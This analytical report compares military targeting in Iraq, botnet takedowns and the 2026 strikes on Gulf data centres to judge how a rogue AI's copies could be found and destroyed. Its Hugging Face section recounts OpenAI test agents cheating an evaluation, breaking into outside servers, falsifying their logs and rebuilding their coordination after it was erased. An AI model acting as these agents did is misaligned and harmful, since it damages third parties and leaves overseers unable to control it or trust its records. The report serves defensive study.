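Finding starts with a lead, perhaps an informant's tip or an intercepted call. Aircraft cameras cover too little ground to search a city, but once analysts have an address, they can watch it. The usual practice was to keep three aircraft on a single target around the clock, even if that left other units with none. The crews followed cars from the house and noted every place the driver stopped, which led them from one suspect to others. Once analysts have fixed a suspect's position, the raiders "finish" by capturing or killing him.

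An ordinary strike would now be over except for the damage assessment. In F3EAD, the raiders search the building for phones, computers and papers, and interrogators question the prisoners (exploit). Analysts work out who else the evidence points to (analyze), then pass the result to whoever can act on it (disseminate). Small Wars Journal describes these last three steps as the main effort of the method. They also explain why the task forces, according to Flynn and colleagues, normally preferred capture, since a dead man can't be questioned and an air strike may burn his papers.

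Raids can multiply much as an AI's copies regrow, but here the growth helps the attacker. If each raid yields leads for more than one further raid on average, the campaign can grow until it runs out of teams. If it yields fewer than one, the campaign dies out, however good the first tip was. Leads quickly lose their value because the people they concern move house as soon as they hear of an arrest. The task force therefore put intelligence officers from several agencies in the same building as the raiders and let junior staff make decisions that had previously required approval from their superiors.

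The task force also chose its targets differently from the air planners of 1991. McChrystal thought that the group depended mainly on its middle managers, who had to travel and communicate to do their jobs. He wanted to remove them faster than the group could replace them, so that each new manager would be younger and less experienced than the last. He did not try to work out which of them was indispensable. Admiral William McRaven, his deputy and later his successor, told Shultz that the task force judged its progress against a bomb-making unit by measuring the fall in output after a strike and timing the unit's recovery, and then hit the unit again.

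### After Zarqawi

The most famous strike of the campaign killed Zarqawi on 7 June 2006. According to Flynn and colleagues, it took more than 600 hours of surveillance. Within a week, his followers announced Abu Ayyub al-Masri as his successor.

Violence kept rising after Zarqawi's death. By Shultz's figures, significant violent incidents in Iraq passed 1,400 a week in September 2006, nearly double the level of the previous summer, and peaked at almost 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007. These counts include many armed groups besides al-Qaeda in Iraq, and nobody can say how bad the violence would have been had Zarqawi lived. Still, the network did not collapse without him.

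By the end of 2009 the figure was below 200 a week. US military deaths fell from 904 in 2007 to 149 in 2009. By then raids were down to two or three a night because the group was doing so much less.

It is hard to say how much of this the raids achieved. In 2007 the United States also sent 30,000 extra troops and adopted a new counterinsurgency strategy, and Sunni tribesmen who had turned against al-Qaeda joined the American side in large numbers, a shift known as the Awakening. In Anbar, a province where the strategy and the tribal alliances had started early, attacks fell from 450 a week to about 150 in the first months of 2007. Shultz quotes an analysis which found that without the tribesmen, violence would still have been at mid-2006 levels when the extra troops left. His evidence that the raids worked comes largely from the men who ordered them. They told him that their teams sensed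 the enemy starting to break down in late 2006, when the published figures on violence were still getting worse. They may be right, but one would expect commanders to remember their own raids as effective.

McChrystal conceded that the task force could not measure precisely how much damage it had done, because it never knew how many managers had originally existed. His colleague General Raymond Odierno described the result as an "irreducible minimum", meaning a badly weakened group can still carry out attacks occasionally.

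Al-Qaeda in Iraq recovered even though Americans and Iraqis killed or captured 26 of its leaders in 2010, among them al-Masri. US forces left at the end of 2011. More than 90,000 tribesmen had served in the Awakening's militias. The Iraqi government had promised them jobs but found jobs for fewer than 10,000, and the group's survivors recruited from the rest. Under a new leader and a new name, Islamic State, the group took Mosul in 2014, routing 30,000 soldiers and 30,000 police in six days.

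### The dispute over killing leaders

Senior Bush administration officials regarded hunting down leaders as "the silver bullet against terrorism", according to the Texas National Security Review (2021). Jordan writes in *Leadership Decapitation* that much of this optimism rests on a belief that a leader's charisma holds a terrorist group together. Political scientists who have tested this on large collections of cases disagree.

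Jenna Jordan, the best-known sceptic of targeting leaders, assembled 1,276 cases of governments doing so between 1970 and 2016, according to NDU Press's (2023) review of her book. Removing the top leader reduced a group's activity more than removing those just below did. But Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as others to renew their attacks within a year of losing a leader, and they were more likely to step up their activity than groups that had lost nobody. She concludes that the tactic sometimes works but is unlikely to do much against organisations such as al-Qaeda, Islamic State or Hamas. In her account, groups survive if they have a bureaucracy that can fill vacancies, local support and an ideology that does not depend on one person.

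Governments go after the insurgent groups that worry them most, which makes it hard to measure the effect of losing a leader by comparing groups that lost one with groups that did not. If the targeted groups stay violent, the killing may not be the reason. In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston avoided this problem by comparing successful and failed attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, using 118 attempts from 90 campaigns. He reasoned that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds, such as whether a leader is home when a bomb hits. After a successful attempt, the war was more likely to end soon, the government was more likely to win, and insurgent attacks were more likely to fall.

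In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Bryan Price studied how long 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008 lasted. Groups that lost a leader were significantly more likely to end. The effect weakened as groups aged and may have disappeared for old ones.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since a group can become more violent this year and still be more likely to collapse within ten years. Al-Qaeda in Iraq counts against the case for killing leaders on both measures. It was less than a decade old when Zarqawi died, an age at which Price's results would favour collapse, yet attacks increased and the organisation outlived him. But a single case doesn't refute an average. The evidence supports little more than the view of the reviewer at War on the Rocks, who treats killing leaders as one tactic among many, with results that depend on the situation.

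### What carries over to software

If every copy of an AI could do every job, a campaign against the copies would have no leader like Zarqawi to kill. It would look more like McChrystal's steady removal of the insurgency's managers, and parts of his method would transfer well.

Speed would matter at least as much against a rogue AI as it did against Scuds in the desert. A Scud launcher needed ten minutes to get away, and its hunters needed fifty to hit it. A large AI copy on a rented server could be easier to catch if it waited to move until somebody noticed it, because the server's owner can switch it off in minutes, while a terabyte of weights takes hours to move over an ordinary business connection. A capable rogue AI would presumably avoid this by having spare copies running elsewhere beforehand.

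Exploiting each capture might work better on software than on people. A seized server could hold records of which other machines it had contacted and which accounts had paid for it. Investigators could also question a captured copy many times, restarting it from the same saved state each time, which no interrogator can do with a prisoner. If all the copies share the same weights, whatever investigators learn about one copy's habits probably applies to the rest. The copy might give false answers or have no information about the others. Even so, the potential intelligence is a strong argument against bombing a data centre that investigators could search, since the bomb would destroy the records that lead to the next one.

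Straining the enemy's ability to replace its losses would work only partly against an AI. McChrystal's raids were meant to lower the quality of the enemy's managers as well as their number, because a man with ten years' experience takes ten years to replace. Copies of an AI are all equally able, so destroying 999 out of 1,000 would leave the survivor just as capable. At most, it would lose notes and passwords that only the others held. An attacker would do better to concentrate on whatever the AI is slow to replace, such as hardware, money and access to other people's machines. McRaven's habit of timing each unit's recovery would also be very useful, because it would help the attacker estimate how fast the AI replaces lost copies.

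People can also be frightened or paid. In Iraq, the Scud crews probably fired less because they wanted to live, and during the Awakening tens of thousands of Sunni tribesmen fought al-Qaeda in return for wages and protection. A copy of an AI may have no such reason to be careful, because its destruction would barely set its goals back if other copies with the same goals were still running. Recruiting some copies to fight the rest would also be difficult, because the tribesmen's interests differed from al-Qaeda's, while identical copies have much less to disagree about. An offer that persuaded one copy might persuade all of them, but nobody knows whether a rogue AI would accept such a bargain or keep to it.

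## Botnet takedowns

Police forces and security companies have fought botnets, which run on other people's computers, for about twenty years. Their record is the closest well-documented precedent for a campaign against a dispersed rogue AI. They have cut several very large botnets off from the criminals who ran them, but they have rarely removed the malware from the infected computers.

### How a botnet gets its orders

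A bot is a program, usually small and simple, that a criminal installs on each hijacked computer. It waits for instructions from the operator, which may be to send spam, steal bank passwords, flood a website with traffic or install another gang's software.

In many botnets, the bots contact command servers that the operator rents or hijacks. A bot finds its server by an IP address or a domain name, so the operator depends on a hosting company, the registry that manages the name, or both. A very large botnet can depend on few servers. TechRadar's *17 million strong botnet of compromised devices dismantled by Dutch authorities* describes action against 200 servers that supported 17 million devices. The company hosting the servers took the botnet offline.

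A peer-to-peer botnet has no command server for defenders to seize. Each infected machine keeps a list of others and passes orders along to them. Such networks can still develop hubs by accident. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen studied Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. They found 710 long-lived machines that appeared repeatedly in the others' lists, and about 97% of the network had listed at least one of them. The researchers think removing these machines could badly disrupt Mozi, but they did not try it.

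### What defenders do

The most common response to a botnet is to seize its servers and domain names. In March 2026, US investigators used warrants to seize domains and virtual servers belonging to four botnets that had hijacked more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). On the same day, police in Canada and Germany took action against the people who ran them.

Defenders who control a domain can also point it at their own machine, a technique called sinkholing. The bots then report to the defenders, who give them no orders but record their addresses to see where the infections are. Defenders have to maintain the sinkhole for this to keep working. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the domains that the spam botnet Srizbi would look for next, but the company ran short of money after about two weeks, and the criminals took the network back.

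Cleaning the infected computers is harder. Defenders can ask internet providers to warn their customers, or they can delete the malware remotely. To delete it remotely, police have to alter computers whose owners have done nothing wrong, so US agents seek a court's permission. Since December 2016, federal rules have let a single judge authorise such access to hijacked computers in five or more court districts. In August 2023, the FBI used court authority to redirect a botnet called Qakbot, which had infected some 700,000 computers, and send the machines a program that uninstalled it. The most recent removal was much smaller. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November US authorities removed the Gootloader malware, which they blamed for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers.

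### Conficker and the machines nobody cleaned

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. Each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names every day and checked them for new instructions. The author needed to register only one of them, so defenders had to block all 250.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and domain registries worked against the Conficker worm with ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. Researchers worked out how Conficker generated its lists of domain names, and the group largely succeeded in registering or blocking them before the worm's author could use them.

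Within weeks, the author responded with a new version. Released in late February 2009, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under more than a hundred different endings, many of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to organise cooperation across more than 100 countries. It blocked most of the names, but slips in March had already let the author move nearly a million machines to the new version. Each of those machines tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so the author could have used a single unblocked name to reach about 1% of them that day. But the new version could also pass updates directly from machine to machine, and some members of the group suspected that the list of names was a diversion.

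In April, Conficker's author, or somebody renting the botnet, used it to sell fake antivirus software. Police in several countries arrested people connected with that business in 2011, but by then Conficker's owners had mostly abandoned the botnet.

Many computers stayed infected with Conficker after defenders had neutralised the botnet. A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million still carried the older versions. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the defenders' logs to track the decline and found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year, or by half about every eighteen months. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their machines, but these had no visible effect. Some internet providers may have decided that a neutralised botnet wasn't worth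 the trouble. Two North American providers that did warn their customers told the researchers that some ignored the warnings and others were soon reinfected.

A decline of 37% a year is about 0.13% a day. Any population of copies that doubled in less than eighteen months would outgrow a cleanup at that pace.

### Criminals who rebuilt

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, was a peer-to-peer network with a list of domain names as a backup. Researchers cited by the law firm Hunton (2014) estimated that it had infected 500,000 to one million computers, a quarter of them in the United States, but Mohammed and colleagues cite a peak of around 200,000. The FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency, Europol and private partners took it over on 30 May 2014, according to the Shadowserver Foundation (2014), a nonprofit that took part. CDRinfo's *FBI Cleanups GameOver Zeus, Cryptolocker Botnets*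 names thirteen organisations that helped, including Microsoft, Symantec and the network operator Level 3. A US court authorised the American measures.

Cutting the machines off did not remove the malware. In six weeks at the end of 2014, the defenders' servers received connections from close to 1.9 million internet addresses with GameOver Zeus infections. The number of machines was probably much lower, because one machine can appear under several addresses. By July 2014, criminals were distributing a rebuilt version, and Asghari and colleagues still called the operation "more a tug of war" a year after it began. The United States charged the administrator, a Russian named Evgeniy Bogachev, but failed to arrest him.

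Two American campaigns targeted TrickBot's command servers before the 2020 presidential election because officials feared that criminals would use the network to disrupt the vote with ransomware. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, acted first, reportedly by sending the bots false settings that cut them off from the servers. Microsoft then obtained a court order in Virginia against servers in the United States. Bajak (2020) reported in *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* that the network had more than a million computers at the time.

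At first the operators seemed largely unaffected. SecurityWeek reported that by 18 October, Microsoft and its partners had taken down 62 of the 69 original servers, and Microsoft had taken down 58 of the 59 new ones the operators had tried to add, leaving eight of 128. The American court order did not cover servers abroad, so Microsoft needed help from hosting companies and other partners around the world. Duo noted that such takedowns are often temporary because the criminals remain free to obtain more servers. TrickBot did recover, and its infrastructure was still among the targets when Europol coordinated a much larger operation in May 2024. Security MEA's *Europol Launches Largest Ever Operation Against Botnets* reports four arrests and over 100 servers taken down in ten countries.

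The takedown of Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to victims' computers, was more thorough. In January 2021, police from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of its servers and, in the officials' words, brought it down "from the inside" (Gizmodo, *‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’ Botnet Disrupted by Global Police Sting*). Ukrainian police arrested two people. The Dutch found a database of stolen email addresses and passwords, and investigators sent information about victims to national response teams worldwide, according to Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation.

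Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in the nine months before the seizure. German police used the captured servers to send the bots an update that deleted Emotet on 25 April, so very few of the old infections can have survived. But Emotet returned that November, when its operators installed a new version on computers that TrickBot still controlled despite its own takedown.

### Sality, a network with no server to seize

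On 31 August 2026, investigators disrupted Sality, a botnet that had run since 2003. Its bots passed orders directly to one another, and its malware attached itself to program files that people copied from machine to machine, so the operator had to do very little to keep it going.

*Peer Pressure* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, explains why the Sality botnet was open to attack. The bots treated any machine that gave the right response as another bot, and the operator could not fix this because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. CrowdStrike put false entries in the bots' contact lists until they could no longer reach one another or the operator. It had used a similar technique against GameOver Zeus in 2014. According to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, a CrowdStrike researcher called the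 Sality takedown the most complex the company had ever carried out.

The US Justice Department, the FBI and the Pentagon's criminal investigators worked with police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, who acted against domains in Europe that supplied the bots with new malware. Europol had been helping to find and remove such infrastructure since 2017. By the estimate in The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), Sality had once given its operator access to as many as a million machines. Only a little over 15,000 were left by the time of the operation.

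Those machines can no longer receive orders, but the malware already on them still works, including a program that diverts cryptocurrency payments to the operator. The Shadowserver Foundation is trying to reach the owners through their internet providers. Nobody announced any arrests. CrowdStrike believes the operator is in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. Nobody knows whether he will try to rebuild.

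### Why some takedowns lasted

| Botnet | How orders reached the bots | Infected machines left | How long the operators lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Domain names, later also peer to peer | Over five million after a year, nearly a million after six | Permanently for most machines |
| GameOver Zeus | Peer to peer, with domain names as backup | Uncertain, probably hundreds of thousands in late 2014 | Rebuilt version within about six weeks |
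| TrickBot | Command servers | No reliable count | Weeks to months |
| Emotet | Command servers | Very few after April 2021 | Ten months |
| Sality | Peer to peer | More than 15,000 | Too early to say |

Botnets with hubs were easier to disrupt, but the operators of TrickBot and Emotet could replace the servers they lost, since a new command server costs little and takes hours to set up. The defenders against Conficker never seized a central server, and won by blocking domain names until its author gave up. Five cases can't settle much, but how the operators responded seems to have mattered at least as much as the shape of the network.

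In every operation, defenders reached the botnet through infrastructure it shared with everyone else. Registries handed over domain names, hosting companies disconnected servers, and internet providers passed on warnings. Defenders seldom needed to know an infected computer's physical location, because a court or company could act on an internet address or domain name. Relying on shared infrastructure also made defenders dependent on other people's consent. FireEye's effort failed for lack of money, and the Conficker group's would have failed if the registries had refused to help.

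These takedowns involved physical force mainly in arrests, which depended on where the suspect was. Bogachev stayed out of reach in Russia, but police arrested one TrickBot programmer in Miami and another in South Korea, and both ended up in US custody. Even the US military's part consisted of sending data to bots and helping to serve warrants.

### How far the analogy holds

Cutting a bot off works because it does little new without orders. Copies of an AI could keep acting on their own, so repeating the Sality operation against them would at best contain them.

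The Mozi botnet shows how long very simple software can last with nobody in charge. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the network an update meant to remove the malware, and most observers considered Mozi dead. Mohammed and colleagues watched it for ten months in 2025 and counted about 12,500 infected devices a day, down from an average of around 17,000 in 2022. They saw no new instructions or versions. Half the infections they tracked lasted less than eleven hours, so the network survived by constantly reinfecting devices. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses jumped from 4 to 1,014. A rogue AI with no operator could presumably persist at least as well, if it could find enough suitable hardware.

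A rogue AI looks weaker than a botnet in its hardware needs. Conficker lasted because it infected millions of cheap computers whose owners didn't notice or didn't care. The owner of a server with eight data-centre accelerators has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for it and wants to use it or rent it out. Defenders would also have far fewer owners to persuade, since a handful of companies hold most of the world's AI chips. Conficker's cleanup record is therefore probably much too pessimistic a guide for large models. It may be a fair guide for small models on gaming computers, whose owners would be the same sort of people who ignored the warnings about Conficker.

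Existing takedown methods would work better against a rogue AI that ran on a few servers and acted through hijacked cameras and routers. Defenders could redirect the devices' traffic, and records of that traffic might lead them to the servers. The AI would still be running, but it could no longer act through most of the devices.

A rogue AI would have no operator to arrest, but this may matter less than it seems, because police failed to arrest the main operator in several of these cases. A rogue AI might also depend on people who rent servers or move money for it, and police could arrest them. But human operators get bored, get scared or find a better business, as Conficker's apparently did, and this has helped defenders more than they usually admit. Nobody knows whether a rogue AI would ever lose interest.

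Defenders are right to worry about speed. Conficker's author needed weeks to respond to a new defence, and Microsoft's staff only just kept up as TrickBot's operators brought in 59 servers. Sality's weakness had gone uncorrected for two decades, which gave CrowdStrike time to take the software apart and plan. A capable AI could change how its copies communicate, and check that new contacts were genuine, while defenders were still working out the previous method. The partners in the Sality operation coordinated in weekly calls beforehand, and a population of copies that doubled every day would grow 128-fold between calls.

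## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Criminals ran those botnets and chose the targets, but in July 2026, about 700 AI agents, each a copy of a model that could use software tools, attacked Hugging Face without any person telling them to. OpenAI had started the agents for a test and didn't learn what they had done until a week after the attack ended. This is the best-documented case of many AI copies acting together outside their instructions, because both companies published accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning.

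### How a test became an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use.

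Many of the tasks may have had no solution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of them. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal service shared by all the agents. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

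The agents wanted to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, hoping the site held records of earlier tests. Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), thought they had come to steal the solutions, and OpenAI's account is similar. METR is probably closer to the truth, because it read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from their actions. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set up the check that worried the agents, so they could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack.

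METR's numbers are estimates. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found mistakes in its work, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

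### The attack and the response

On 10 July, the agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. Early the next morning, one of them extracted internal data from the company's servers, and that afternoon another began running its own commands there. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

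At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July by cancelling the stolen credentials and asking Modal, a cloud company, to close off a machine the agents were using. It did this without knowing who was attacking or where they were.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July, an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were now breaking into its own research systems. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face.

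OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

Containing the agents took OpenAI longer than stopping the test. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had locked away the weights and reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives. On 29 July, they shut down one more version that they had missed. Since OpenAI overlooked a version of its own model on its own systems for six days, an outside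 force searching other people's computers would have little basis for declaring that it had shut down every copy.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the same internal service since May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI switched to a fresh version on 6 July, which erased all their messages, and allowed testing to resume the next day. The agents had a new message board running by the afternoon of 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model while earlier boards existed, so its copies may have learned the habit there.

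### Where an AI runs and where it acts

An AI runs where chips do its calculations, but it can act far away, wherever its instructions take effect. In this case, the two places belonged to different companies.

| Place | What happened there | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | The agents ran and exchanged most of their messages | OpenAI |
| A machine that a customer rented from Modal | The agents relayed commands and data | The customer or Modal |
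| A user's account at an unnamed storage company | The agents kept credentials and files | The user or the storage company |
| Hugging Face's servers | The agents took data and ran commands | Hugging Face |

Hugging Face could see its own servers and whatever had connected to them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, which came from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (temporary, walled-off computing environments) and were directed through public websites. The company did not know which model was behind the attack. It assumed the attacker was human and suggested that they had used either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules or an open model without restrictions.

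A commander who wanted to strike back using those records might have mistaken the machine at Modal, which belonged to another victim, for the source of the attack. Destroying it would have damaged a data centre full of other people's work while the agents carried on at OpenAI. The public websites were no better as targets. The records showed plenty of activity, but none of it would have let her locate the agents themselves, which is the "fix" step of the targeting cycle.

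Hugging Face's investigators had one good lead, the network name of an OpenAI server, which they mentioned when OpenAI contacted them on 20 July. Such a name identifies an organisation rather than a building, and the attackers might have hijacked that server as they had other machines. Still, Hugging Face knew from the name whom to call, which was much more useful than a set of coordinates.

OpenAI didn't need coordinates to stop the agents either. It controlled the software that had launched them, so its staff could stop them by command, a power that "kill switch" bills would require developers to keep. OpenAI had this power throughout the attack but didn't use it because nobody there knew the attack was happening.

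### Nine days to identify the agents

Attribution, or establishing who or what carried out an attack, took nine days from the first break-in on 11 July, even though conditions were close to ideal. The two companies already did business with each other, both had kept detailed records, and neither had any reason to protect the attacker. Hugging Face also used AI to go through its logs, which by its own estimate took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to handle real attack data, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines.

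Luck also helped, because the alarm on 19 July was about agents' activity inside OpenAI that was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had all stopped on 13 July, the server name in Hugging Face's records might have been the only lead.

The agents had also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The cases it noticed were all small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. But investigators rely on the same records, and a rogue AI that wanted to hide from them would have reason to falsify more.

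News of the Medicare incident in Australia, which also involved OpenAI, took far longer to reach the people affected. Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, twelve weeks after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI knew. Better forensic work could shorten the time to discovery, but the delay after that depends on how quickly a company tells the people affected. In a national crisis, a government might have to choose its response before the company had discovered or disclosed the incident.

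### Coordinators without a commander

Nobody put any agent in charge, but some began directing others. About ten hours after the message board started, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it its notes, and the new agent began assigning work. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to this agent. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

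The agents were not especially disciplined. They developed rules for holding or vetoing one another's plans, but one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and took the silence as consent. But they were easy to recruit, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack, even though their reasoning shows they recognised that it was outside their task.

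Some agents also took risks for the group. Agents acting as recruiters persuaded others near the end of their budgets to try experiments that might make them fail their own tasks. This fits the idea that copies of an AI would be harder to frighten than Scud crews, although failing a test is much less serious than being destroyed. However, at least one agent called off its experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

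The eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. Nobody can tell whether the drop came from losing the coordinators, as it would after a successful strike on the leadership, or from losing the many ordinary agents that stopped at the same moment. The agents had also failed to find what they were looking for at Hugging Face, which may have contributed to the drop. By 13 July, another agent had become an important coordinator of what remained.

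The message board mattered more than any one agent. In Baran's terms it was a hub, since most of the agents' communication went through a single service that OpenAI controlled. But erasing the earlier board had delayed the agents by only about a day once testing resumed, and they had found several other places to leave messages. The notes also outlasted the agents that wrote them. A later group found the board after 13 July and adopted its methods. On 19 July, copies of a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the internal service. Containing such a group would require deleting its notes and stored passwords as well as stopping its copies.

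### Copies that stayed on OpenAI's systems

OpenAI had launched the agents itself, on systems it controlled, so although they were numerous, they were not distributed in the way that would make a rogue AI hard to destroy. They left a small program running on Hugging Face's servers to fetch and carry out their orders, much like a bot. OpenAI's technical report describes no agent copying model weights to outside hardware or starting a copy of itself there, though it doesn't expressly rule this out. The public account of what happened after 13 July relies largely on OpenAI's own statements, because METR's investigation stopped at that date and did not cover the company's response.

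The attack therefore provides considerable evidence about how hard it is to find a group of agents from the damage they do, but very little about how hard it would be to destroy copies that had spread. These agents could break into a well-defended company, and Palisade's tests show that other recent models can install working copies of themselves on poorly defended machines. If one agent had done that on a server outside OpenAI's control, the copy would have kept running after the test stopped, and OpenAI would have had to search for it with records no better than Hugging Face's.

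## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026

A government that traced a rogue AI's copies to a data centre could bomb the building. Much of what is known about bombing data centres comes from the war that began in late February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran fired back at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American bases, and its drones hit buildings belonging to Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider.

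### What the drones hit

According to 404 Media, Amazon at first reported only that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, late afternoon in the Gulf, causing sparks and a fire. The fire department cut the power to the building, including its generators. Some 17 hours later, services began to fail in Bahrain, and for most of the next day Amazon blamed a "localized power issue". Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a timestamped copy of the company's notices, shows that Amazon first mentioned drones just after midnight UTC on 3 March. Amazon said drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and another had exploded near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it.

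Amazon identifies the sites only by code. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* places the Emirati sites in Abu Dhabi, but they were probably in Dubai. Business Insider obtained an internal Amazon document that uses Dubai's airport code for them, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech report. The document lists a direct hit at one site and an indirect hit, with a smaller fire, at another. At the worst site, 14 racks of rented computers were out of service and five more were affected. Water from the firefighting then got into the building and the cooling failed. A large data centre has hundreds of racks or more, so the drone probably did most of its harm through fire, water and loss of power.

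| Amazon zone | What happened to it | State on 3 March | State in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, mec1-az2 | Direct hit, 1 March | Badly impaired | Data beyond recovery |
| UAE, mec1-az3 | Direct hit, by Amazon's public account | Badly impaired | Recovery under way |
| UAE, mec1-az1 | No reported hit | Running, with some faults | Recovery under way |
| Bahrain, mes1-az2 | Drone exploded nearby | No power | Data beyond recovery |
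| Bahrain, a second zone | Trouble from late March | Running | Data beyond recovery |

Customers in both countries had trouble using rented computers, file storage and databases, as well as the control panel they needed to move their work elsewhere. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) reports that the effects reached banks, payment services, food delivery and transport.

Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. On 2 March it expected repairs in Bahrain to take at least a day. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that on 30 April the company expected the UAE to take several months, and that 37 services there were still disrupted. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a copy of Amazon's status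 page from November, still lists a major outage in both countries. Amazon owned the buildings and knew what was in them, yet it took six and a half months to establish what it had lost, and an attacker assessing the damage from outside would know far less.

The attacks continued after early March. Amazon dates the failure of the second Bahraini zone to April, but a customer's log, Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), records trouble there by 24 March, when drones were again active in the area. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reports that nobody could independently verify this. The region had been offline since April, so the missiles may have hit a building that was no longer running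 any services, in which case customers would not have noticed.

### Whether these were the first such attacks

The Intercept calls the March strikes the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history, and Balents (2026) repeats the claim in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*. The Guardian more cautiously wrote of "perhaps the first documented instance", according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026).

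The word "private" matters here, since Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed one of its early cruise missile attacks on Ukraine at a government data centre. Ukraine had changed its law shortly before the invasion so that it could move government data to commercial clouds abroad, and the copies stored there survived.

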